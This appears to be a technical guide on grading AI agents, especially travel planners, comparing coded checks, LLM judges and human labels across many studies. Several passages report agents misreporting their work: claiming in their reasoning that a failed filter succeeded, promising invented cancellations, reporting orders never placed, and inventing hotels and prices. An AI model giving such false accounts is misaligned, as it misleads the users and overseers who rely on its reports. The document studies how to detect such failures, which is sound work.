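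Checking whether a task was done is usually easier than doing it. On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, the checking agent completed 66.7% of the checking tasks in an average of 6.2 steps, compared with 53.6% of the original tasks in an average of 14.7. Across more than 3,000 runs on three phone benchmarks, ProRe's verdicts matched the benchmarks' own checks 93.7% of the time, compared with 88.4% for the best grader that used only the record of the run.

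Dai and colleagues also tested the system on AndroidWorld, adding one part at a time. Their results show how a more accurate grader can give a less accurate estimate of the pass rate. The table gives the errors as a share of all runs.

| Grader | Accuracy | False passes | False fails | Error in pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | 88.8% | 7.7% | 3.4% | +4.3 points |
| With planned checking tasks | 91.4% | 1.7% | 6.9% | −5.2 points |
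| With checking tasks and claims | 93.1% | 3.4% | 3.4% | 0 |

The checking tasks removed most of the false passes but doubled the false fails, so the grader went from overstating the pass rate to understating it by a slightly larger amount. In the complete system, the false passes and false fails happened to cancel out. AndroidWorld has just over a hundred tasks, so some of these percentages represent only a few runs.

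ProRe costs about six cents per task, but it can only grade a run while the phone is still in the state the agent left it in, so it cannot regrade old logs. An agent that only writes an itinerary leaves no such state to inspect. A grader could look up the trains and hotels again, but if a fare had risen since the agent wrote the itinerary, it might fail a plan that was correct at the time.

When no environment is available, a grader may be able to reconstruct the outcome from the log. Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, did this at PayPal for shopping and payment assistants whose simulated tools had no real database behind them. Each of their 208 scenarios states the user's goal, the starting facts, the expected final state and how the agent should behave. One model reads the log and infers what the database would contain after each step. For example,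 a product search changes nothing, and a request to add $200 to a balance changes the balance only if the tool response indicates success. An LLM judge then compares the inferred final state and the agent's messages with the scenario.

Two experts labelled 50 conversations, and in 82.7% of them both agreed with the judge about whether the agent had achieved the goal. In a separate check of 50 inferred states, human reviewers found 92% correct by majority vote. Switching the judge to Gemini 2.5 Pro lowered the measured success rates of five agents by 5 to 12 points but did not change their order. The approach also requires the developer to specify the right final state in advance, which is possible for a refund or a particular booking but not for an open-ended trip.

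### The final reply or every step

Any grader can detect a fault only if the fault changes something the grader reads. Mohammadi (2026) tested this in *trajectory-judge* with a simulated customer-support desk. A script handled refund requests correctly by verifying the customer, looking up the order, reading the policy, checking eligibility, issuing or refusing the refund, and replying. Mohammadi then inserted one fault into each of 300 copies of these runs and added 100 clean runs.

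Four of the six kinds of fault left the final reply exactly as it was in the clean run. In these, the agent looked up the order again instead of the policy, requested the policy for a non-existent product, skipped the eligibility check, or refunded the wrong amount. In the other two, the agent stopped early or added an invented promise to its reply.

Two judges used the same model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters. One received only the request and the reply, while the other received the whole run and instructions to check each step. For each kind of fault, Mohammadi took the share of faulty runs that a judge flagged as faulty and subtracted the share of matching clean runs that it flagged. A gap of 1 means the judge flagged every faulty run and no clean one, and a gap of 0 means it flagged both at the same rate.

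| Fault | Faulty runs | Gap, reply only | Gap, every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four kinds that leave the reply unchanged | 200 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Agent stops early | 50 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Invented promise in the reply | 50 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

The reply-only judge flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with each of the four hidden faults, but it flagged the matching clean runs just as often because the replies were identical. Overall, it flagged 33 of the 100 clean runs. The judge that checked each step flagged all 200 hidden faults and none of the clean runs, although with only 100 clean runs, its true rate of false fails could be as high as 3.6%.

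Reading every step did not make the judge check the reply. One agent told the customer, "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although nothing in the run mentioned a subscription. The judge went through all six steps, found them correct and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. It caught one of the experiment's four invented sentences, an apology with a voucher, all 8 times it appeared, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. Asking the judge separately whether the record supports each claim in the reply might help, though Mohammadi did not test this.

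Mohammadi also varied the evidence and the instructions separately. When the judge could read every step but was told to judge only the reply, its gap on the hidden faults was 0.69 instead of 1. It still caught every refund with a skipped check or a wrong amount, but only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order instead of the policy. Instructions to check each step did not help when the judge saw only the reply.

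A smaller model with 8 billion parameters flagged 397 of the 400 runs, so it caught nearly every fault but did not distinguish faulty runs from clean ones. Taking a majority vote over three gradings by the larger model tripled the computation without a measurable benefit. When Mohammadi reran the reply-only judge on a newer version of the software that runs the model, it flagged 23 of the clean runs instead of 33. An update like that could move a reported pass rate by several points even if the agent, the judge and the prompt stayed the same.

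Inserted faults may be easier to catch than an agent's own mistakes. Mohammadi had the 14-billion-parameter model handle 60 support cases itself, and automatic checks passed 47 of them (78%). The step-checking judge passed a similar number, 50 (83%), but it missed 7 of the 13 failures, in which the agent stopped after looking up the order and gave a reply that sounded like a resolution, and it flagged 4 runs that the automatic checks had passed. The reply-only judge passed just 31 (52%). The automatic checks could not detect two of the six kinds of fault, so they may have missed some failures too.

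### Tool responses and the agent's reasoning

A record of every step may contain the agent's tool calls, the tools' responses and the agent's own reasoning. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested which of these a judge needs. The runs came from MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which agents look up patients' records and order tests, drugs and referrals. Ghafouri made 416 faulty runs from 193 correct ones by inserting one clinical error into each, such as a tenfold dose or a skipped laboratory test. Six open-weight models then graded the faulty and correct runs with different amounts of evidence. These are their average results when they had instructions to check each step, with the gap calculated as in Mohammadi's experiment:

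| Judge reads | Gap, final answer unchanged | Gap, final answer changed | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the tool responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Showing the judges the tool responses made a large difference, especially to their sensitivity, the share of correct runs they marked as correct. Sensitivity was 61% with the tool calls alone, which would have greatly understated the pass rate of a good agent, and 93% with the responses added. A judge that sees an agent report a potassium level of 3.1 can't tell whether that is right unless it also sees the laboratory result. A travel judge has the same problem with a fare or a departure time.

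Showing the judges the agent's reasoning did not improve the results overall, and it made them worse at catching misreported values, where the gap fell by 0.18. Lù and colleagues saw a possible cause in their web runs. In one run, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then wrote in its reasoning that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run. These results favour leaving the reasoning out, unless a condition for passing depends on it.

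Better evidence helped more than a better model in this study. Individual judges had gaps of 0.67 to 0.81 when they read the full record, but close to 0 when they read only the final answer. Specialised medical training did not help. MedGemma 27B had a gap of 0.73, compared with 0.81 for Gemma 3 27B, the general model of the same size. MedGemma also missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while no other judge missed any.

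Changing the instructions made a difference of at most 0.10 when the evidence stayed the same, but vague instructions may still have caused some errors. Ghafouri read 40 explanations that judges gave for passing a run as safe. In nine, the judge noticed that a reported value contradicted the patient's record but passed the run anyway. Defining any such mismatch as a failure would make this error less likely.

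### Screenshots and long runs

For agents that use websites, much of the evidence is on the screen, and a long run may include more than a hundred screenshots. Lù and colleagues gave a judge built on GPT-4o mini a screenshot of the final page, its accessibility tree (a text outline of the page, like the one a screen reader uses), both or neither. The precision and sensitivity they report imply that the judge passed about 40% more runs than the experts did when it saw the tree, 32% more with both, 21% more with the screenshot and 22% more with neither. More evidence about the last page did not make the count more accurate. Some of the errors came from missed details in the request. One user asked an agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent stopped after putting it in the cart, but the judge decided that it had bought the cereal.

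The final page may also be the wrong one to look at. If a user asks for flights under a certain price, the crucial evidence may be a filter that the agent set ten screens earlier. Xue and colleagues designed a grader, WebJudge, to find such screens without sending the whole run to the final judge. It works in three steps:

1. A model reads the task and lists the key requirements, such as a restaurant's location and minimum rating.
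2. The model describes each screenshot, rates its relevance from 1 to 5 and keeps those above a threshold.
3. The model reads the task, the requirements, the selected screenshots and the list of actions, and decides whether the agent succeeded.

WebJudge ignores the agent's final answer because such answers often contain false claims. This works when the result is visible on a website, but it would not work when the task is to write an itinerary, because the grader has to judge the final answer itself.

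To test it, Xue and colleagues created Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. Six web agents attempted the tasks. At least two people labelled each run, and a third settled disagreements. With GPT-4o as the underlying model, WebJudge agreed with the human labels on 83.6% of runs, compared with 79.4% for Pan and colleagues' method, which uses only the last screenshot, and 73.9% for He and colleagues' method, which uses every screenshot. WebJudge's agreement stayed fairly high even for runs of 80 steps, while the other two methods became much less reliable as runs grew longer.

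WebJudge overestimated or underestimated pass rates depending on its underlying model. With GPT-4o, its estimates were too high for all six agents, by an average of 7.8 points, while with o4-mini, a reasoning model, they were too low for all six, by an average of 3.8 points. For a third version, Xue and colleagues trained a small model to select the screenshots. This version matched human judgments on 87.0% of runs and needed only two calls to a large model per run.

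Xue and colleagues also ran WebJudge on the runs that Lù and colleagues collected. The table shows four agents' success rates on WebArena according to the experts, the benchmark's rule-based checks, Lù and colleagues' GPT-4o judge, and WebJudge with each of two models.

| Agent | Experts | Rules | GPT-4o judge | WebJudge, GPT-4o | WebJudge, o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% | 52.6% | 33.3% |
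| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% | 46.2% | 32.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% | 44.9% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% | 30.3% | 14.5% |

The rules understated every agent's success rate, and the GPT-4o judge overstated it. Both ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, although the experts put GPT-4o nine points ahead. The errors varied too much between agents for a fixed adjustment to correct them. The GPT-4o judge overstated Llama 3.3's success rate by 5 points and Qwen2.5-VL's by 19.

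WebJudge with o4-mini had the highest precision of these learned graders, at 82.0% over all five benchmarks. But it marked so many successful runs as failures that it understated Claude's success rate by 22 points. Averaged over three of the benchmarks, its pass rates differed from the experts' by 10.5 points, compared with 9.8 for the rule-based checks and 5.9 for WebJudge with GPT-4o. A developer selecting clean training data might choose the o4-mini version, but the GPT-4o version would be better for estimating a pass rate on these tasks.

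### Combining code with a judge

Rule-based checks and LLM judges tend to make different mistakes, so a developer can often catch more faults by using both. In Ghafouri's study, a rule-based checker with access to the patients' records caught 71% of the inserted faults, and a majority vote of the six judges caught 87%. Together they caught 97%. The results for each kind of fault show why:

| Fault | Faulty runs | Checker | Majority of judges |
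|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| Order contradicts the test result | 60 | 100% | 85% |
| Required test skipped | 38 | 100% | 95% |
| Misreported value | 60 | 70% | 35% |
| Order reported but never placed | 60 | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong clinical code | 60 | 0% | 100% |

The checker had no rule for clinical codes, so it missed every wrong one, but the judges caught them all. The judges sometimes overlooked a missing step, which is easy to detect with code. For every kind of fault except misreported values, one of the two methods caught all the cases. The 3% that both missed must therefore have been misreported values, about a fifth of that group. A misquoted fare in an itinerary is the same kind of fault, so the code that compares quoted prices and times with the tool responses needs particular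 care.

The 97% figure does not measure how often the combination fails correct runs. If a run fails whenever either method flags it, every correct run that either method flags becomes a false fail. Ghafouri selected the correct runs partly because they passed the checker, so the checker could not wrongly flag any of them. In ordinary use it might, as the rule-based checks for web agents often did.

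Combining two methods also helps little if both miss the same kinds of fault. In Mohammadi's experiment, the step-checking judge caught 257 of the 300 faults. A set of eight rules caught 200, but the judge had missed only two of those. No rule checked the final reply, so both methods missed most of the invented promises.

### A procedure for choosing

1. Write code for every condition that code can settle, such as the total price. Try it on a few good plans with unusual formats or solutions to see whether it wrongly fails them.
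2. If the agent was supposed to change something, such as a booking, query the result directly. If no query exists but the environment is still open, use a grader that can inspect it. If only the log remains and the right final state is known, have a model infer the state from the log.
3. For the remaining conditions, start with a capable general model as a judge. Give it the request, the pass definition, the tool calls and responses, and the final answer. Leave out the agent's reasoning. If the runs are too long, select the relevant steps first.
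4. Ask the judge about each condition separately, and ask whether a tool response supports each factual claim in the final answer.
5. Take a few dozen runs that people have passed, insert one known fault into a copy of each, and grade both versions. Reject any judge that flags the faulty copies about as often as the originals.
6. Consider training a reward model if thousands of labelled runs on similar tasks are available. Check its calibration as well as its ability to pick the best run.
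7. Compare the two or three best candidates on a labelled sample, using sensitivity and specificity. Then keep the model, the prompt and the software version fixed for as long as the pass rates need to be comparable.

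## How graders go wrong on itineraries and plans

Graders tend to make the same kinds of mistakes on itineraries. They pass bad plans because they miss an impossible connection or an invented hotel, and they sometimes reject a workable plan because the route is unusual. A developer who knows which mistakes to expect from a grader can often predict whether the estimated success rate is too high or too low, and can prevent many of the mistakes with a little code.

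Many studies of faulty itineraries measure the agents that write the plans, not the graders that check them. For example, *ITI-VALIDATOR* (Gadbail, Desai and Karlapalem, 2025) used coded rules to check flight schedules that three language models wrote for travel among four to six cities. The rules rejected 48% of the four-city schedules by a version of Gemini 2.0 and all of those by LLaMA2-7B. Both models are now old. The results suggest which faults to look for, but not how often a grader would miss them.

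### An itinerary with planted faults

Suppose a user in Shanghai asks for a two-night trip to Beijing by train, for at most 3,000 yuan including meals, with a museum visit on the first afternoon and a hotel somewhere quiet. The agent proposes a train that arrives at 13:28, a museum visit at 13:30 and two nights at the "Jade Lane Courtyard Hotel", which it calls a peaceful retreat. The agent lists 1,106 yuan for the return train, 1,560 for the hotel, 400 for meals and 120 for tickets and the metro, and gives the total as "about 2,900".

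| Problem | What catches it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Two minutes to get from the station to the museum | Code | Times in the plan, travel time from a map |
| The costs add up to 3,186 yuan | Code | Itemised prices |
| No tool returned this hotel | Comparison with tool responses | Hotel search results |
| The hotel may not be quiet | Judgement | Guest reviews, location |

Code that adds up the agent's own figures would catch the overspending here. But if the agent had invented a price of 1,300 yuan for its invented hotel, the total would have been 2,926 yuan and the plan would have passed the budget check. The developer should therefore compare every price with the tool responses before adding them up.

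The only evidence that the hotel is quiet is the agent's description, so a judge that accepts it is just repeating the agent's claim. If the hotel were real, the judge could read its reviews, though careful people might still disagree about whether a hotel on a side street near a bar is quiet.

This itinerary would be a poor test of a judge, because a judge that detected only one of the faults would still correctly fail it. A better test would follow Mohammadi's method and use copies of the itinerary with one fault each, plus a corrected copy for comparison.

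### Experiments on language models as plan verifiers

Researchers have tested language models as plan verifiers on puzzles, where a program can determine exactly whether a plan is valid. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) used 100 problems from Blocksworld, in which a planner rearranges stacks of blocks. GPT-4 wrote a plan and then checked it using a separate prompt. If it found the plan invalid, it tried again, for up to 15 rounds. A program then checked each final plan. GPT-4 had accepted 54 of the 55 valid plans and 38 of the 45 invalid ones, so a pass rate estimated from its verdicts would have been 92%, when the true rate was 55%.

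The figure of 38 out of 45 probably overstates how often GPT-4 would accept an invalid plan it saw only once. The process stopped as soon as GPT-4 approved a plan, so GPT-4 had up to 15 chances per problem to approve a bad one. It reviewed about 3.5 plans per problem on average, so it rejected roughly 250 plans in total. A developer who lets an agent retry until the grader approves will get a rate of false passes that is inflated in the same way.

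In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-5 to judge plans from PlanBench, a planning benchmark. The reported precision and sensitivity imply that 57.6% of the plans were valid.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Sensitivity | Plans passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.4% | 97.0% | 68.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-5 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 57.6% |

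GPT-4o rejected almost a third of the valid plans, so it understated the pass rate by 17 points, whereas GPT-4 had greatly overstated it on Blocksworld. GPT-5 made almost no errors, even at low reasoning effort. Current models can probably do as well on such problems. But a PlanBench problem states everything the verifier needs, while a travel grader also has to find the relevant facts in a long record and interpret what the user meant.

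Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Guided LLM Reasoning for Error Diagnosis in Vehicle Routing Problems*, tested whether GPT-4.1 could find errors in vehicle-routing problems, which are closer to timetables. Solving one means planning delivery routes within limits such as vehicle capacity and customers' delivery times. For each of 48 types of problem, they inserted up to 200 errors into 20 problems. The errors were in the problem data, not in finished routes, but finding them takes similar reasoning. For example, a customer's delivery window might close before any vehicle could get there, much as a museum visit might begin before the traveller could arrive.

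| Types of constraint in the problem | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found by reading | 87% | 79% | 72% | 57% | 54% | 22% |
| Errors found with code | 99% | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98% | 99% |

Detection rates depended heavily on the type of error. In the simplest problems with delivery windows, GPT-4.1 found 95% of the formatting errors but none of the impossible windows. In the simplest problems with distance limits, it found none of the places that were too far away.

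The share of errors found also fell as the number of errors rose. In the problems with delivery windows, it dropped from 79% with 5 errors per problem to 64% with 15. A grader has to find only one error to fail a plan, so plans with more errors are not necessarily more likely to pass. The plans most likely to get a false pass are those with a single error of a kind the grader cannot work out.

Prompting the model to reason step by step or criticise its own answer helped little. On the problem type with the most constraints, these methods raised detection from 31% to at most 35%, while having the model write and run checking code raised it to 98%. Code also reduced false alarms. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 correct problems of seven types, it reported 31 errors when it only read them and none when it used code. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4 showed a similar pattern. All three models are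 more than a year old, so their detection rates may not match those of today's graders.

Code that a model writes can be wrong too. In *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025) had six models solve trip, meeting and calendar problems and logic puzzles, either directly or by writing a program. The direct answers were better in 15 of 24 combinations of model and task. When the programs gave a wrong plan or none, the usual reason was a constraint the model had written incorrectly, such as treating a start time as an end time. A program with this mistake can run normally and return a wrong answer.

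The results probably differ because the routing problems came as standardised data files, while the scheduling problems were written in ordinary language that the model had to interpret. Travel requests are also written in ordinary language. A developer can let a model draft the checks, but a person should compare each check with the pass definition and try it on plans with known faults.

### Travel times and overlaps

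Itineraries often leave out travel times between places. A grader may wrongly pass a plan because its activities are in a sensible order, even though the timetable leaves too little time to travel between them. To check for this, a developer can sort the labelled runs by the shortest gap between two activities. If the grader's specificity is much lower for plans with short gaps, it is probably not checking whether there is enough travel time.

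Code is better suited to this. It can convert all the times to one time zone, sort the activities, reject overlaps and compare each gap with the travel time from a map. Qi and colleagues' travel benchmark uses the same travel-time model for the check and the agents' travel-time tool, so that no plan fails because of a figure the agent could not look up.

A check can wrongly fail a plan when it uses different figures from those given to the agent. Gadbail and colleagues' validator required each journey to take at least the flight time plus four hours for airport procedures, but the prompt told the models to allow the flight time plus one hour and nothing more. A schedule that followed the prompt exactly would have been three hours short on every flight, so some of the reported planning errors may be false fails.

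LLM judges can also be too strict about dates and times. In *NOMOS* (2026), an LLM judge and a coded checker assessed whether airline and retail agents had followed company policy. In 30 of their 77 disagreements, the judge was wrong about a fact that could be checked in the record. Four times, it ruled that a booking made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour cancellation window. Seven times, it objected to a cabin change because the passenger might already have flown part of the trip, although every flight had yet to depart. Most of the other disagreements were about how to interpret the policy, and three were the checker's mistakes.

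### Sums and budgets

Agents often state a total, and a judge may accept it without adding up the items. A rounded total such as "about 2,900" makes this more likely because it doesn't look like a figure that needs checking. The judge may also overlook that a price is per night, per person or one way. These mistakes usually make a trip look cheaper than it is, so they mostly produce false passes.

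The judge in *NOMOS* approved six baggage charges that the agent had calculated incorrectly. Its reasons concerned whether the customer had confirmed the change, not the amount. Asking the judge about each condition separately may prevent this kind of oversight, but code should calculate the charge.

For each item, the code needs a price and a quantity, such as two nights for three people. It also needs a rule for missing prices, because counting them as zero would make a plan that leaves out the hotel's price look affordable. To find budget errors in past verdicts, the developer can recalculate each total and plot it against the user's limit. A cluster of passes just above the limit suggests that the grader relied on the agents' own totals.

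### Geography and opening hours

A judge may infer a venue's location from its name, assume that two attractions are close because guidebooks mention them together, or confuse two railway stations in the same city. These mistakes can cause a false pass when the places are too far apart, or a false fail when a hotel in the right city is named after a district in another one.

The remedy for geographical mistakes is to give the grader coordinates and routes from the map tool, not just place names. These mistakes often involve the same few places, so grouping the grader's disagreements with the annotators by venue will usually reveal them faster than reading the runs in order.

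To check opening hours, a grader has to work out the day of the week, find the hours for that day and make sure the whole visit fits. A grader given "open 9:00–17:00" may pass a visit that starts at 16:45, or one on a Monday when the museum is closed. If false passes cluster on one weekday, closing days are a likely cause. Qi and colleagues' coded check requires the visit to fit within the opening hours and last a minimum time.

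Weekdays can also be wrong in the benchmark itself. *MetroLLM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for metro kiosk assistants, gave a weekday that did not match the date in 90 of its 114 descriptions of the time. This did not change any expected answers, because the metro's status, open or closed, was the same on both days. The same mistake could change the verdict on an itinerary that includes a museum closed on Mondays.

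### Conditions that span several days

Some conditions are impossible to check one day at a time. A hotel may require a minimum stay, a user may not want to eat at the same restaurant twice, and the budget covers the whole trip. A judge that finds each day acceptable may pass a plan that breaks one of these conditions.

*HiMAP-Travel* (Bui, Li and Liu, 2026) describes a five-day plan from tests on TravelPlanner that cost $1,642 out of a budget of $1,900. The hotels for the first three nights met their minimum-stay rules, but for the fourth night the agent chose a room with a two-night minimum, although the traveller was leaving the next day. A grader has to combine a rule from a search result with departure details from another part of the record to notice this.

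Long records make such checks harder. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three LLM judges with human annotators on the runs of coding agents. The judges agreed well with the annotators on whether an agent had read certain files or used too many resources, but did poorly at judging whether it had followed its instructions, which required tracking all its actions through long log files. Newer judges may do better than these 2025 models, but the result is a reason to measure a travel grader's specificity separately for short and long trips.

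To reduce these errors, a developer can have code turn the plan into a table with one row per night, showing the city, the hotel, its minimum stay and the money spent so far. Code can then check the numerical rules, and the judge can read the table instead of working out these details from the plan.

### Venues and prices that no tool returned

Agents sometimes recommend places they did not find in their search results. *ItinBench* (2026) found that up to 51% of the places some models chose were not in the data supplied to them. A grader may wrongly pass a plan with this error because an invented hotel can have a plausible name, address and price.

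Judges have trouble catching misquoted facts even when they have the evidence. In Ghafouri's medical runs, a majority of the judges missed 18 of the inserted faults that could have led to at least temporary harm, and all 18 were misquoted values.

*EVIDENT* (2026) found a similar weakness in judges of agents that operate computer screens. Human annotators and LLM judges rarely disagreed about whether an agent had completed its task. They disagreed more often about whether the evidence supported the agent's answer, especially when the evidence was visual, such as an icon or a page's layout.

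A second judge can catch some errors that the first one misses. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025) used one to review the verdicts on 1,500 travel conversations with GPT-5.1, after its researchers noticed that the first judge sometimes overlooked invented facts. The second judge lowered about 3% of the scores, mostly because of invented facts. However, it could only lower scores, so it could not correct false fails. It may also have missed some of the same errors as the first judge.

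A more reliable check extracts every venue, price and time from the plan and looks for each one in the tool responses. The main risk is that it will wrongly fail a plan when the agent translates or shortens a name. Bui and colleagues used name matching to keep their agents from repeating venues, and the repeats it missed had names that differed too much to match. If the tools return an ID for each venue, the agent can include it in the plan and the code can match on the ID instead.

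### Stale data

Travel facts can change between the agent's search and the grading, so a grader that looks them up again may fail a plan that was correct at the time. A rise in false fails when the developer regrades the same runs later is a sign of this problem. An LLM judge may also rely on outdated facts from its training, and so reject a new train service or pass a restaurant that has since closed. A sign of this is an explanation that cites a fact that isn't in the record.

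For recorded runs, the remedy is to save every tool response with its date and tell the judge to treat those responses as the facts. Developers who want to test new agents on old tasks can also replay saved responses. *MobilityBench* (2026), a benchmark for route planning, does this with map data that its developers captured when they prepared the correct answers. It counts any tool call it cannot resolve as a failure by the agent, which could penalise an agent for a reasonable request that the benchmark's developers had not anticipated.

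*GroupTravelBench* (2026), a benchmark for planning group trips, replays saved tool responses and uses a language model to simulate missing ones. In one test of four agents, saved data covered only about 38% to 67% of their tool calls, but each agent's average score across four of the benchmark's measures was within 0.6 points of its score with live data. This suggests that replay need not distort the results, though individual plans could still have received different verdicts.

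### Unstated needs

Users don't mention everything they need. Someone travelling with a baby may assume that the agent will avoid a hotel with four flights of stairs and no lift. If the judge grades only against the written request, it may pass a plan that this user could not follow. But if it adds requirements that the user does not have, it will fail plans that should pass. Human annotators have the same difficulty, so frequent disagreement among them suggests that the pass definition is incomplete.

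A developer can make some of these needs explicit. Qi and colleagues assign certain types of traveller a list of required facilities, and a program checks whether the places the agent booked have them. The verdicts are consistent, but they cover only the needs the developer thought of in advance.

Another approach is to grade whether the agent asked. In *Beyond Itinerary Planning*, a simulated user has a profile hidden from the agent and reveals details only when asked. One agent planned a drive from Foshan to Dali without asking for the departure time, and assumed the trip began that day. The judge flagged this and gave the agent 3 out of 5 for both planning and interaction. For recorded runs with real users, the grader should count a need only if it appears in the conversation, the user's profile or the pass definition, so that it doesn't judge the agent on information nobody provided.

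### Polished plans accepted on appearance

A well-organised itinerary with a friendly introduction can look more reliable than it is. *Behavior2Trip* (2026) examined 180 plans by six systems and found that they were usually complete and correctly formatted, but often included places the traveller could not realistically visit. A judge that takes completeness and good formatting as signs of a workable plan will give many false passes.

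*GroupTravelBench* shows how much the quality of a plan's presentation can differ from its feasibility. An LLM judge scored the agents on how well they used their tools, avoided invented facts, dealt with the group and presented the plan. Separate coded checks tested whether the plan was valid.

| Agent | Judge's score (out of 100) | Valid plans |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 92.3 | 8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85.2 | 1% |
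| Qwen3.5-Plus | 62.2 | 12% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 57.3 | 7% |

The judge was not necessarily wrong, because it was told to assess the agent's process and not the validity of the plan. But a developer who used its scores to measure success would have greatly overestimated all four agents and ranked GPT-5.1 above Qwen3.5-Plus, which produced far more valid plans.

To test a grader for this weakness, a developer can take plans that human reviewers have rejected and have a model rewrite them in more attractive prose without changing any facts. If the grader passes more of the rewritten plans than the originals, appearance is affecting its verdicts. The developer can then convert every plan to a plain list of times, places and prices before grading it. The original text is still needed to check any claims the list leaves out.

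### Valid but unusual plans

A grader may fail a good plan because it is unusual. For example, the plan might put the traveller on a night train to save on a hotel, or leave six hours between flights to see a city. These false fails lower the pass rate, especially for inventive agents. A developer who looks for grading errors only among the passes will miss them, but having people review a random sample of the failed runs as well can catch them.

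Coded rules are especially prone to this mistake. One of Gadbail and colleagues' rules rejects any journey that takes more than twice the minimum time, and another rejects any stay shorter than two days. These limits might suit a relaxed holiday, but a business trip with one night in each city would fail. Mohammadi found a similar problem with a rule that required customer-support agents to follow a fixed sequence of steps. The rule caught all 50 runs with an inserted wrong step and raised no false alarms on the scripted clean runs, but it also flagged 27 of the 47 real-agent runs that had passed the other checks. Testing a rule only on correct runs that follow the same script doesn't show how it will treat an agent that works differently.

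LLM judges can be too strict as well. *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that serve groups of people, compared the verdicts of a recent model, GPT-5.6-sol, with those of three annotators. The model agreed with the majority of the annotators on 89.3% of the judgements, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. But on criteria that penalise bad behaviour, all its errors were penalties that the annotators would not have given. By contrast, the judge in *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, was too lenient in 79 of its disagreements with people and too strict in 69.

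The grader should check a plan against the task's conditions instead of a reference answer, so that it doesn't reject unusual plans that meet them. Amonkar and colleagues did this for their trip and meeting problems by writing out every constraint and accepting any solution that satisfied them all. When an LLM judge fails a plan, a developer can also require it to name the broken condition and quote the evidence. If the judge can do neither, a person should review the run.

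### Errors in the reference database

A check that compares plans with a database will repeat any errors in the database. Bui and colleagues found several in TravelPlanner's database while investigating why their agents failed. It had 347 records with prices below $10, about 1.6% of the total, and 142 of these were priced at $0. An agent trying to stay within a budget has a reason to choose a hotel listed as free. The budget check will also treat the hotel as free, so it may pass a trip that the user could not afford.

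Some plans also failed because accommodation had a misleading name. For example, the database lists a "Spacious Williamsburg 1BR" in Austin, Texas, but Williamsburg is a neighbourhood in New York. According to Bui and colleagues, the benchmark's evaluation program treats such mismatches as violations, even though the agent chose a place listed in the right city. They attribute 41 of 637 failures (6.4%) to geographical inconsistencies, most of them involving misleading names.

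The effect on the pass rate is uncertain because the analysis lists 473 failures in one place and 637 in another. Only the first count fits a pass rate of 52.65% on 1,000 test requests. If the 41 cases came from one set of 1,000 runs and all deserved to pass, the true pass rate would be about four points higher than reported.

Missing data can cause errors too. *TripCraft* (2025), another travel-planning benchmark, removed some incomplete entries and filled others with default values. Default values let the checks run, but they may be wrong. For example, if a museum had no recorded opening hours and the default were nine to five, a check could approve a visit on a day when the museum was closed.

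An independent audit can reveal these errors, which go undetected when a grader is compared with the database or with labels from annotators who used the same database. For *MetroLLM-Bench*, an annotator from outside the project reviewed 50 expected answers against the network maps and fare rules, and confirmed all 38 routes that could be checked, 36 of 38 fares and 49 of 50 outcomes. One of the three objections was correct. The expected answer gave the fare for two adults, but the task called for one adult. This mistake recurred in all six metro systems the benchmark covers because they share the scenario, but it did not affect any reported score.

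A developer with limited time can start with the records most likely to be wrong, such as those with prices of zero, missing opening hours or names that mention another city. Tasks that several agents fail for the same reason are also worth checking, because the fault may be in the data.

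## Checking the grader against human annotators

Better evidence, clearer instructions and a little code can prevent many of a grader's mistakes, but the developer still has to measure how often the rest occur. The developer draws a sample of runs, has at least two people label each one independently without seeing the grader's verdicts, settles their disagreements, and then compares the labels with the verdicts. Taking a shortcut at any of these steps can make the grader look better or worse than it is.

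### Drawing the sample

The sample should come from the same runs whose pass rate the developer wants to estimate. It should exclude any runs the developer used while adjusting the grader's prompt, because the grader will probably do unusually well on those.

The simplest design is to have annotators label a random sample of runs, but this wastes effort when most runs have the same outcome. If an agent succeeds on 90% of its runs, a random sample of 200 will contain about 20 failures. If the grader correctly fails 18 of those 20, its measured specificity is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 70% to 97%.

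A developer can instead label equal numbers of runs that the grader passed and failed, then weight each group's results by its share of all runs. If a grader passes 800 of 1,000 runs and annotators label 100 from each group, each labeled run counts as 8 runs in the passed group and 2 in the failed group.

| Grader's verdict | Runs | Labelled | Successes among the labelled | Estimated successes | Estimated failures |
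|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 800 | 100 | 95 | 760 | 40 |
| Fail | 200 | 100 | 20 | 40 | 160 |

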